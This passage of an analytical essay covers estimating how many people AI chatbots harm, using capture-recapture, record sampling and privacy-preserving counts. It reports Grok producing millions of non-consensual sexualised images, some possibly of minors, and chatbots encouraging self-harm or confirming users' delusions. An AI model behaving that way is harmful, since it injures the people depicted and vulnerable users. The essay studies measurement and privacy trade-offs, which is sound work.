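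CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original pictures. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, it therefore couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a photo or created a new image, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, still calls about three million images non-consensual, though some may not depict a real person.

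Other published figures differ partly because they cover different sets of images. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, found about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December in the stream it monitored. CCDH's total averages about 190 sexualised images per minute across everything Grok posted, whether or not the person consented.

Bouchaud came closest to counting people, identifying more than 350 public figures. They appeared in about 6% of the 20,000 images, or three or four images each on average, though many of these images weren't sexual. Bouchaud thinks most of the other images probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, but doesn't estimate how many people they showed.

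For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite a count of 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, in 2023. That is about eleven videos per person. The forum allowed only celebrities as targets, which probably made the people easier to count. This ratio can't be used to estimate how many people Grok's images depict, because most of those people probably weren't famous.

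CCDH couldn't have estimated the number of people by scaling up its sample either. Suppose the three million sexualised images showed 300,000 people, ten images each. The sample contained about one in 230 images, so it would rarely include the same person twice. Its roughly 13,000 sexualised images would show about 12,700 different people. Multiplying by 230 would give nearly three million people, about ten times the true number.

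### Matching at the victim's request

X could run face recognition on all the images, but many victims might experience this as another intrusion. The company whose chatbot had sexualised a woman's picture would then measure her face, even if she had never used Grok. If the company kept the results, it would have an index of victims that a stalker could misuse. Staff who checked uncertain matches would also have to look at the images again. In The Citizen's *10,000th victim of child sex abuse rescued, says Interpol*, Jürgen Stock, then head of INTERPOL, said a child is "re-victimised" each time someone shares or views an image. Victims may not want even well-meaning strangers to see such pictures, though Stock wasn't criticising investigators.

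Victims can choose to register their own images. StopNCII.org, a service for adults, calculates a hash of an intimate image on the person's own device and shares only the hash, not the image, with participating platforms. This doesn't require anyone to measure the victim's face. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that X lists the use of these hashes among its safeguards.

Hash matching works well for blocking known images but poorly for recognising repeat victims. A hash can find copies of a picture that a woman already has. If someone makes a new fake of her, it will have a different hash, and she will have to find and register that one too. Unless the service records which hashes came from the same person, it can't tell whether fifty hashes represent one victim or fifty.

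A company could instead let people register their faces and search for new fakes of them. Comparing one woman's face with three million images takes three million comparisons, while comparing all the images with each other takes 4.5 trillion. With one false match per million comparisons, she would get about three false matches, few enough to check herself. The company would first have to confirm that the face was hers, perhaps with a live selfie. Otherwise, a stalker could register her photo and receive every fake of her.

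If a woman registered, her consent would answer the objection to measuring her own face, but the software would also have to measure everyone else's face in the images. The company could reduce this intrusion by deleting those measurements after each search. It would learn how many images showed each woman who registered, but nothing about victims who didn't know the fakes existed or didn't want to look for them.

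## How many people were harmed, if the links are uncertain?

Searching for a woman's face when she asks can't show how many other people a company has harmed. The company can work out limits on that number from very little information, and estimate it with a little more, without matching every record to a person.

### From a weekly figure to a yearly one

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate shows how wide such limits can be. About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million of 800 million, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. These signs indicate possible distress but do not establish that ChatGPT caused harm.

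If both numbers stayed the same for a year, the 52 weekly counts would add up to 62.4 million. But this is a total of user-weeks, so someone who shows the signs in ten weeks adds ten to it. Based on the weekly figure alone, the number of people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed the signs every week, to 62.4 million, if nobody showed them in more than one week.

Even one fact about repetition would narrow the range. Suppose half of each week's users had also shown the signs the week before. At most 600,000 people could then be new each week, which limits the year's total to 31.8 million. The total would also be at least 1.8 million, because any two consecutive weeks would include that many different people. Counting over longer periods would also help. If OpenAI found three million different users in every four-week period, the year's total would be between three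 million and 39 million.

Neither the October post nor OpenAI's May 2026 post on safety summaries gives a figure for how many users repeatedly show signs of distress. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show how people's ordinary use of ChatGPT develops over time. The company can evidently measure some changes of this kind, but that work does not cover distress.

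Most newer weekly figures multiply the old share by a larger number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied 900 million by 0.15% to get 1.35 million people a week, and Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* repeated the result. The calculation is right only if the share hasn't changed since October 2025, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

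The number of people affected is also uncertain when one person can fall into several categories. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It noted that some users fall into more than one of these groups, so the share in at least one could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%, or from 1.2 million to about three million people.

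False alarms can distort a yearly count much more than a weekly one. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 400,000 of the 1.2 million users flagged each week are false alarms, spread at random over all users, while the other 800,000 are the same people every week. Over a year, the false alarms would affect about 20.5 million different users. They would make up a third of each weekly count but 96% of the yearly count. In practice, false alarms would probably be less random, since the same crime novelist might set off the detector every week.

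### Duplicates in incident databases

People outside the company can't count its users, so they often rely on press reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to use such reports to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support for either.

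A language model searched the AI Incident Database and estimated how many harms each matching entry described. It found two entries for 2024, with an estimated two harms in total, and twelve for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Two of the twelve entries account for almost all of this increase. Both are composites, which describe a general problem instead of a single event. One is about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other is about OpenAI's figures on users showing signs of suicidal thoughts. The model seems to have turned an estimate of distress into a count of harms. Of the other ten entries, six are about individual people, three are about safety tests, and one is a composite based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

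The main problem in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor was repetition. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates. Many entries were about an act of self-harm or the lawsuit that followed, so one case could easily enter the monitor several times. The three cases involved four harms, probably because one was a murder-suicide, in which case even an accurate count of cases would have been one lower than the number of victims.

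Adding the databases together would create new duplicates. The six individual cases in one database and the three in the other make between six and nine, depending on how many appear in both. Matching entries is also harder when the databases record different things. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public catalogue, and found that their data fields differed. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database had 657 entries and AIAAIC had 905. If there were no duplicates within either database, together they covered between 905 and 1,562 different incidents.

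Companies' own figures can be ambiguous in the same way. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, a French news article, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Several of those reports may concern the same user, and one report may concern several people in danger.

### An estimate of conversations, not people

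Mengesha and colleagues also made an estimate that didn't depend on press reports:

1. They estimated how many people in the United States used chatbots each week. The number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that OpenAI's 0.15% applied to every week and every chatbot.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

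This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, but neither number is an estimate of how many people had them. The method counts each affected user once a week, so a man who has one such conversation in each of ten weeks adds ten to the total. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that one user may have several of these conversations, and that a conversation lasting more than a week may count more than once. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini can also count twice in the same week. But a woman who has five such conversations with one chatbot in a week counts only once, so the method can undercount conversations.

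Their numbers set limits on how many people sought such support. In December 2025, about 365,000 users a week did (0.15% of 243 million). The total for the year, before the third step, was about 12 million. If everyone used only one chatbot, between about 365,000 and 12 million different people had these conversations in 2025.

The third step is the weakest because the shares come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warned that error rates in those tests don't represent ordinary use. There may have been far fewer than 4 million harmful conversations.

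Mengesha and colleagues trust the trend more than the totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while all conversations of this kind tripled, so the chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation. But if users came back more often in 2025 than in 2024, harmful conversations could have increased without any increase in the number of people harmed.

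They also recommend giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. By that standard, OpenAI's weekly figure is barely usable for a year, since the range runs from 1.2 million to 62.4 million, a factor of 52. Over two years the factor would be 104, which exceeds the limit.

### Estimating the people on no list

Even a perfectly matched list contains only the victims somebody recorded. Researchers can estimate how many others there are with capture–recapture, a method that biologists use for wild animals and that human rights researchers have adapted to estimate unrecorded deaths in Syria. New Lines' *Tallying Syria's War Dead* explains that in the original version, researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch already have tags.

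Suppose 200 people harmed by a chatbot complain to the company and 150 report the harm to a helpline, with 30 people on both lists. The complaints list then contains 20% of the people on the helpline's list. If it also contains 20% of all the victims, there are 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 of them. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of people on both, and *N* is the estimated total. The two lists name 320 different people, so the other 680 are on neither.

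The estimate depends heavily on accurate matching. If ten of the 30 people gave the helpline another name and the company failed to recognise them, it would find only 20 people on both lists and estimate 1,500 victims. Those ten false splits would add ten to the number of known victims but 490 to the estimated number of unknown ones. Ten false merges would reduce the estimate to 750.

The formula relies on several other assumptions:

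- Both lists cover the same group of victims. If the complaints list covers people harmed from January to April and the helpline's list covers people harmed from March to June, only people harmed in March or April can be on both, and the estimate will be too high.
- Everyone listed was really harmed. A false claim on either list also raises the estimate.
- Being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the company gives every complainant the helpline's number, more people will be on both lists and the estimate will be too low. If it pays complainants to keep quiet, the estimate will be too high.
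- On at least one of the lists, every victim has the same chance of appearing.

The last assumption is especially doubtful when some people are harmed repeatedly, because each harm gives them another reason to complain. Suppose a chatbot harms 900 people once and 100 people ten times, and each harm has an independent 10% chance of putting the victim on each list. Someone harmed ten times then has a 65% chance of appearing on a given list. Each list will contain about 155 people, with about 51 on both, so the formula gives about 468 victims instead of 1,000. Repeat victims will also make up about 34% of the people on at least one list, though they are only 10% of those harmed.

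The company could avoid this error by making separate estimates for people harmed once and people harmed ten times, which would give the correct totals of 900 and 100. But it would first need to know which of the listed people were repeat victims, and its matching may not be good enough to identify them.

Lists drawn from the news have a similar bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases miss unreported cases and include too many incidents involving large companies from English-speaking countries. If two databases use the same newspapers, the overlap between them may mostly show which cases those newspapers covered.

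Some people have no chance of being on any list, so capture–recapture can't count them. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg's family didn't learn that she had confided in ChatGPT until a friend looked at her laptop months after her suicide. If nobody had looked, an outside count of people who died after such conversations would almost certainly have missed her.

With more than two lists, researchers can use the overlaps to estimate how the lists depend on one another, which helps with some of these problems. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2016), in *Technical Memo for Amnesty International Report on Deaths in Detention*, used four lists of people killed in Syrian detention and averaged over many possible relationships between the lists. They estimated 17,723 deaths, about a third more than the 13,340 on the lists, with a 95% range of 13,409 to 18,713. They warned that the true number was probably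 higher, partly because some victims had no relatives or neighbours left to report them.

When the lists contain incidents instead of people, the unseen incidents may have fewer victims than the known ones. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) therefore treats the number of unseen incidents and the number of deaths in each as separate unknowns. If a database has 100 chatbot incidents with an average of twelve victims, and the capture–recapture estimate is that 300 more are unseen, multiplying by twelve adds 3,600 victims. But if those incidents went unseen because they had only two victims each, they add only 600. Either total may also count some people more than once, because the same person can be a victim in several chatbot incidents, which can't happen with deaths.

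### Including doubtful matches in the range

A company can calculate the total under many possible sets of matches instead of choosing one. Suppose it is sure that 24 people are on both the complaints list and the helpline's list, and another 12 pairs of names each have a 50% chance of being the same person. Software can make thousands of versions of the combined list, deciding each doubtful pair at random in each one. It calculates a total for each version, then adds the uncertainty that would exist even if every match were certain, because who ends up on a list is partly luck.

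The estimates in the next table use a standard correction for short lists, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, so the first one is slightly below 1,000.

| Matches between the lists | Estimated victims | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 30, all certain | 978 | 700 to 1,260 |
| 24 certain, each of 12 others decided at random | 981 | 680 to 1,280 |
| 24, because all 12 doubtful pairs are wrong | 1,213 | 810 to 1,610 |
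| 36, because all 12 doubtful pairs are right | 819 | 610 to 1,020 |

If the doubts about the pairs are independent, they barely widen the range, because some pairs will turn out to be right and others wrong. But if all twelve are doubtful for the same reason, such as matching only on a common name and a large town, the company may be wrong about every one of them and should report the wider range of about 610 to 1,610.

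Price and colleagues used a similar method for a different uncertainty, which was whether someone had died in detention when the records didn't show it. They made 25 versions of the data with different guesses and averaged the results.

Their matching software also made errors in both directions. In a test on difficult pairs, it missed 4,521 of the 32,031 matches that human reviewers had made and added 3,089 that the reviewers had rejected. If the overlap between two lists had errors at the same rates, the missed matches alone would raise the estimate by about 16%. With the false matches included, the estimate would be only about 5% too high. A company can't count on its errors largely cancelling out, so it needs to measure both kinds and adjust for them.

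### Tracing a sample of records

A company can also estimate the number of victims by tracing only some of the harm events. It picks records at random and searches all its data for other harms to the same people. If *k* is the total number of harm events that the person in a sampled record suffered, then

number of victims ≈ number of harm events × average of 1/*k*.

Suppose one man missed 25 of the fifty doses and 25 other people missed one each, which makes 26 victims. In a typical sample of ten records, five will be his and five will belong to different people. If *k* is the number of doses missed by the person in each record, the average of 1/*k* is (5 × 1/25 + 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.52, and multiplying by fifty gives 26.

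People with many records are more likely to be in the sample, and averaging 1/*k* corrects for that. Averaging *k* itself gives 13, and dividing fifty by 13 gives the wrong answer of about four victims.

The formula works only if the company searches all its records, not just the sample. Price and colleagues criticise a 2014 report on Syrian detainees for what may have been this mistake. Its investigators examined 5,500 of about 55,000 photographs of bodies, concluded that most people appeared in four or five photographs, and estimated that the whole collection showed about 11,000 people. If the sample left out some of each person's photographs, each person appeared in more photographs than the investigators concluded, and the collection showed fewer people than they estimated.

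Missed links cause a milder version of the same error. If the company finds only five of the man's 25 records each time it traces him, the average of 1/*k* rises to 0.6 and the estimate rises to 30 victims. But searching carefully for the other records of ten people is much easier than matching every record in the database.

### Following consenting users over time

Tracing a sample of records still depends on what the company can find in its logs. The company could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to link all their conversations for a year. Those who agreed could also list their other accounts and the other chatbots they used, and say whether they followed the advice and what happened next.

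Suppose 10,000 ChatGPT users take part. At a rate of 0.15%, about fifteen will show signs of suicidal planning in any week. Over a year, this could be the same fifteen people every week or as many as 780 different people. If the researchers find 195 different people, that is 1.95% of participants, or 15.6 million of 800 million users. The 95% range, allowing only for sampling error, is about 13.4 to 17.8 million, far narrower than the original range of 1.2 to 62.4 million. The company would need to link the conversations of only one user in 80,000. It would also learn how many people showed the signs in one week, in two weeks and so on, which can't be learned from OpenAI's published figures.

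The biggest difficulty is that people in distress may be less willing to take part. If they were half as likely to agree as everyone else, the true total would be about 31 million. The company could detect this by comparing the weekly rate among participants with the rate among all users, which it already estimates. It could then give more weight to participants who showed signs of distress. But this can fail if people who are in distress every week refuse more often than people who have one bad week, because the weekly rate doesn't separate the two groups. People may also write less openly when they know researchers are reading their conversations.

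Measuring rare harms requires much larger samples. If a fault harms one user in a million each year, there is a 99% chance that a sample of 10,000 users will contain no victims from that year. No sample of users will include third parties who don't use the chatbot, so researchers would also have to survey the general public to find them.

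## What does tracking users cost in privacy, and can the cost be cut?

A company that followed 10,000 volunteers for a year would hold 10,000 linked histories, and one that searched all its users for repeat victims could hold millions. A linked history reveals things that no single conversation does. One conversation may show that somebody skipped a heart pill, another that somebody's marriage is failing, and a third that somebody teaches music in a particular town. Linked together, they show that a music teacher in that town has a heart condition and a failing marriage, and her pupils' parents could probably work out who she is.

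### What a linked history reveals

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, points out in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. Suppose the teacher's country has ten million people, of whom one in 100 lives in her town, one in 200 has her heart condition and one in 2,000 teaches music. Separately, these details fit 100,000, 50,000 and 5,000 people. If the details are independent, only 0.25 people on average would fit all three, so there is about a 78% chance that nobody else in the country does.

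People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of their 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 12% concerned moods and personality, and 4% concerned physical health. On average, 52% of these messages fell in the first half of a person's history, so people kept revealing things at about the same rate. Each extra session a company links to a person is therefore likely to add to its profile of them.

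Harmful conversations probably contain more personal data than most. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of the conversations it examined, but in 51% of those about health and more than half of those about mental health. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues report a much lower figure, 8.1%, for 100,342 conversations that users had shared through public links. They looked only for disclosures that created a privacy risk, and consider their figure a lower bound because people had chosen to share these conversations.

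In the longest shared conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people become less careful as they go on. But someone drafting a letter of complaint may leave their name and address until the end.

Deleting what people say about themselves doesn't remove all the personal information from their messages. Zaman and Garimella took out the messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked a language model to guess those facts from the rest. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed 95% of the Indian users in the right country but only 53% of the Pakistani ones, and it guessed the right age group for none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

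Linking matters more for some of these facts than for others. When the model guessed someone's country or gender correctly, it usually needed only the first 5% of their history, but for age it typically needed 70%. Wrong guesses are also a danger. If a company used such guesses to fill in missing fields before matching records, it might mistake a Pakistani woman who asked about software one day and her pregnancy the next for two people, an American man and a Pakistani woman.

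### How Anthropic's interviewees were found

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its AI had held with professionals about how they used AI. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to find out who the 125 scientists among them were:

1. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work.
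2. For each one, an AI agent searched the web for publications that fitted the description and rated its confidence in each.
3. Li checked the seven interviews with a "very high" rating by hand and accepted the matches for six.

Each attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes. Some of the matches were to a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Li checked the matches against the transcripts, but the interviewees did not confirm them, so a mistake is possible, though unlikely.

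Scientists are easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their work, which most heart patients don't. But other people can be identified in the same way. In several interviews, no single answer identified the scientist's project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more details until the combination pointed to one. Details accumulate in the same way when a company links someone's sessions.

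Being identified could have hurt these people, some of whom had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that may have broken their employer's rules. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Most people harmed by a chatbot haven't given comparable consent.

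### Who else could use the links

The EDPB lists people who might try to identify someone in a dataset, including rogue employees, partners, neighbours, journalists, the police, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. A list of repeat victims would be unusually useful to many of them. Someone who stole it would get people's worst conversations, already sorted by person, without having to search for secrets among millions of ordinary chats about things like recipes and essays.

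The law can also force a company to hand over records. Zaman and Garimella note that companies already keep chat logs under court orders and prepare them for advertising. If a company has linked Ines's sessions about her marriage, her husband's lawyer might ask a court for them. Advertisers would want the list too, because someone who has followed bad advice five times may be more likely to buy a fake cure.

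A well-meaning company can also do damage by linking conversations. Suppose Viktor asks an AI how a character in his crime novel might get into a locked flat, and his neighbour complains bitterly to it about an ex-girlfriend. Neither conversation would worry a reviewer much, but if software wrongly links them, they look like the plans of one dangerous man, and the company might report one of the two to the police. Even correct links can mislead, because a nurse who writes training material about suicide may have fifty alarming sessions and need no help.

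### Does monitoring keep people away?

Some people may stop confiding in a company's chatbot if they expect the company to link their conversations. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

 Respondents to that survey considered them more sensitive than emails, but less so than text messages and phone calls.

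If monitoring drove these users away from the chatbot, the consequences could be serious, because some of them might then talk to nobody. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) asked people why they had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They found it easier to reach than human text lines, and 26% didn't want to burden another person.

The closest evidence on deterrence comes from Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read about four of the study's nine privacy controls and rated how having each one would change their willingness to use a chatbot.

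Participants gave the most favourable ratings to deleting conversations or the whole account, and to an option to keep a conversation out of the account's history. The odds of a more favourable rating were 60% lower for a switch that turns off the chatbot's memory than for deletion, and 75% lower for processing on the user's own device. These are relative figures, so they don't show that any control put people off. The low rating for processing on the device partly reflects confusion. One participant thought it meant carrying on the conversation on another device.

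Participants also disagreed about what makes them safe. In their written answers, 121 described an account as protection because a login keeps other people out, while 110 thought it safer not to be identified at all. One worried that being honest about mental health could lead to a police visit. Another refused to use a chatbot with an extra login step because it could legally link the conversation to them. About one in six doubted that any control would protect them.

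These are statements about imaginary chatbots, and Kwesi and colleagues surveyed only people who already used real ones for support, so the study can't show how many people monitoring has driven away or would drive away. But the control that respondents valued most also destroys the evidence of earlier harm, which makes it harder for a company to find repeat victims.

Deterrence would also distort the count. If a notice about monitoring led half of the people in distress to stop using a chatbot, the number of harmful conversations might halve. The company could mistake that drop for an improvement in the chatbot's safety.

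### What EU law allows

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts why and how a company may link a user's data but doesn't forbid it. Under its purpose limitation rule, a company can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pill provides data to get an answer, so the company has to justify also using that data to search for repeat victims.

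The GDPR is more lenient about statistics. It treats them as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if the company has proper safeguards, but its preamble says nobody should use the results for decisions about a particular person. A company could rely on this to count its victims, but not to find Ines and write to her.

Data minimisation limits the company to the data it needs. To count the people harmed by the dosing fault, it may need a code for each user, but it hardly needs their names or their conversations about holidays. A related rule limits how long the company may keep data in a form that identifies people.

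Article 9 bars a company from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the need to defend a legal claim. The EDPB cites a court ruling that a dataset mixing sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive if the company can't process the parts separately. A single conversation about a heart pill could therefore bring a user's whole linked history under Article 9.

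Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't need to know who someone is doesn't have to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If a man who never logged in asks for copies of all his conversations, the company doesn't have to build a tracking system to find them. But if he supplies details that identify them, the company can no longer refuse on the ground that it doesn't know which are his. Article 11 doesn't prohibit linking a person's conversations, and it doesn't release a company from duties under other laws, such as those on product safety.

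### When is a code personal data?

Replacing names with codes doesn't usually exempt a company from the GDPR. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Its example is an advertising company that receives no names but recognises visitors across several websites by a code derived from their devices. The code identifies them because the company uses it to decide which adverts each person sees. A code that groups fifty missed doses under one man would also identify him if the company used it to change how the chatbot answered him.

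Coded data may not be personal data for an outsider who receives them, because the codes may prevent the outsider from identifying anyone. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held this in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them, labelled with codes, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the writers it would do so. The court held that the duty to inform people depends on what the original holder knew when it collected the data. The Board could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about the transfer even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

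An AI company that gave coded harm records to independent researchers would be in a similar position. The records might be anonymous for the researchers, but the company would still have to tell its users that it was sharing them. If the researchers worked on the company's instructions, the EDPB would judge the records from the company's point of view, and they would be personal data for both. Conversations are harder to make anonymous than tables of numbers, because replacing a user's identity with a code leaves any identifying details in the text. A contract forbidding the researchers to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB says it can only supplement technical protection.

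These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this went further than the court had.

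The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article explaining when coded data fall under it. On this reading, little would change for an AI company that holds both the codes and the accounts they refer to.

The privacy group noyb reads the same text very differently. It warns that user numbers and network addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. It also objects to another article, which would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. If noyb is right, companies could more easily link sessions, both to protect people and for advertising. None of this is law yet. According to The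 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

### Can protecting repeat victims justify linking?

The argument for linking a user's sessions is that some people can't be protected without it. If a chatbot confirms a man's delusion in fifty separate sessions, each session may look like a minor lapse, and he is the person least able to notice the pattern. Asking for his consent may not help, because he doesn't think anything is wrong. A company might also use privacy mainly as an excuse not to look, since it can't be blamed for a pattern it never saw.

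The usual reply is that linking needs more than a good purpose. It must also be likely to work, there must be no less intrusive method that would do the job, and the benefit must be worth the intrusion.

Matching anonymous conversations by writing style often fails to show which ones came from the same person, because false links can far outnumber correct ones. The company would intrude on the privacy of thousands of people and still not know which of them had been harmed repeatedly.

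Whether a less intrusive method exists depends on what the company is trying to do. To estimate how many people were harmed, it can follow volunteers instead of linking everyone's conversations. To warn the man who keeps missing doses, it has to recognise him, but it can start by comparing the account codes on the fifty harmful records and leave his other conversations alone. The drawback is that a file containing only someone's harmful sessions, though shorter than a full history, is more painful to have exposed.

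The last condition is the hardest to judge. A warning that stops a heart patient from missing more doses could save his life, which may make the intrusion seem small. The man with the delusion is a harder case because, if he believes that somebody is watching him, a message revealing that a company has connected his conversations could make him worse. The company might do better to correct the chatbot's behaviour towards him without mentioning the pattern, though it would then be tracking him in secret.

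### Codes that expire or differ between services

A company can reduce the loss of privacy by making the links between users and their records temporary. It calculates each user's code from their account number and a secret key, and replaces the key every month. Once it has deleted the old key and removed the account numbers from the records, it can no longer use the codes to work out whose records they are. Without a secret key, anybody with a list of account numbers could calculate the codes and match them to the records.

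Changing users' codes regularly means missing some repeat harms. If a code lasts thirty days, two harms to the same user twelve days apart will share a code 60% of the time. The median gap between repeat fraud reports within a year was twelve days in Correia's Welsh study, so a monthly code would miss many such pairs. Harms more than thirty days apart would never share a code.

Overlapping codes would link more of the repeated harms to one person. Each record could carry two thirty-day codes, with the second changing halfway through the first. Any two harms to the same person less than fifteen days apart would then share at least one code. But the overlap would also let the company follow a frequent user from one code to the next as long as the sessions continued. Only people with long gaps between sessions would regain their privacy, and repeat victims are often frequent users.

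Generating users' codes with a different key for each service keeps two companies' records apart, as the tags in personhood credentials do. One company can do the same internally by giving its safety and advertising teams different codes for the same woman. The safety team can then recognise a repeat victim without making her easier for the advertising team to target. An independent body could hold two services' keys and match their codes in serious cases to find people harmed by both. But a court could also order it to match them, and a thief would need to break into only one place to get both keys.

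### Keeping the count on the user's device

The record linking a user's harms could also stay on that user's phone. Whenever the company's software detected a harmful answer, it would signal the phone, which would add one to a private tally. After the third missed dose in a month, the phone could suggest calling a pharmacist, and the company would never learn that the three harms happened to one person.

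Storing the count on the user's device protects people from a breach of the company's servers but not from those around them. Several people in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues were more worried about a partner or relative picking up their phone than about hackers. A violent husband who found a tally headed "harmful conversations" on his wife's phone would know to look through her chats. The count would also be wrong if one person used both a phone and a laptop, or if two people shared a tablet, and it would disappear if the owner replaced the device.

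Keeping the tallies on people's phones wouldn't prevent monitoring, because the company would still have to examine each conversation to detect the harm. If the tallies never left the phones, the company couldn't learn how many people were harmed repeatedly. Phones could report their tallies with random error added, but then the company would need many reports to get a useful estimate.

### Counting people without keeping a list

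A company that only wants to know how many people it has harmed can use a sketch, a small summary that gives an approximate count. One simple kind starts as a row of 1,000 empty boxes. For each harm event, the software hashes the person's identifier to choose a box and ticks it. The same person always gets the same box, so harming them again leaves the row unchanged.

If one man missed all fifty doses, the row would have one tick. If fifty people missed one each, it would have about 49, because a few people would land in the same box. The software corrects for these collisions with the formula

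number of people ≈ −*m* ln(*E*/*m*),

where *m* is the number of boxes and *E* the number still empty. With 951 of 1,000 boxes empty, the estimate is about 50.

The company can throw away the identifiers as it goes, but the row isn't fully private. Anyone who knew the hash function and Marta's identifier could look up her box. An empty box would mean she hadn't been harmed, and a ticked one would mean she probably had, since only about 5% of people outside the list would share a ticked box by chance. A secret key would stop outsiders from looking her up, but not the company.

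To protect her from the company as well, the software can flip boxes at random, ticking some empty ones and clearing some ticked ones. If it flips each box with 27% probability, a ticked box is no longer strong evidence about anyone. The company can subtract the average effect of the flips, but its estimate of how many boxes were really ticked still has a standard deviation of about 30. That is too imprecise to count fifty victims, but the error from flipping would hardly matter in a much larger row with hundreds of thousands of victims.

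A sketch also can't show how often anyone was harmed, because it records someone harmed fifty times the same way as someone harmed once. And it counts identifiers, so one person harmed through fifty accounts would appear as about fifty people.

### Differential privacy for people and for events

A published count can reveal that a particular person was harmed. If a company reports 50 victims one day and 49 after Marta asks it to delete her data, anyone who knows about her request can guess that she was one of them. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count, and it sets a precise limit on what the result can reveal.

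Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of the data that differ only in what the company wants to hide. A random procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

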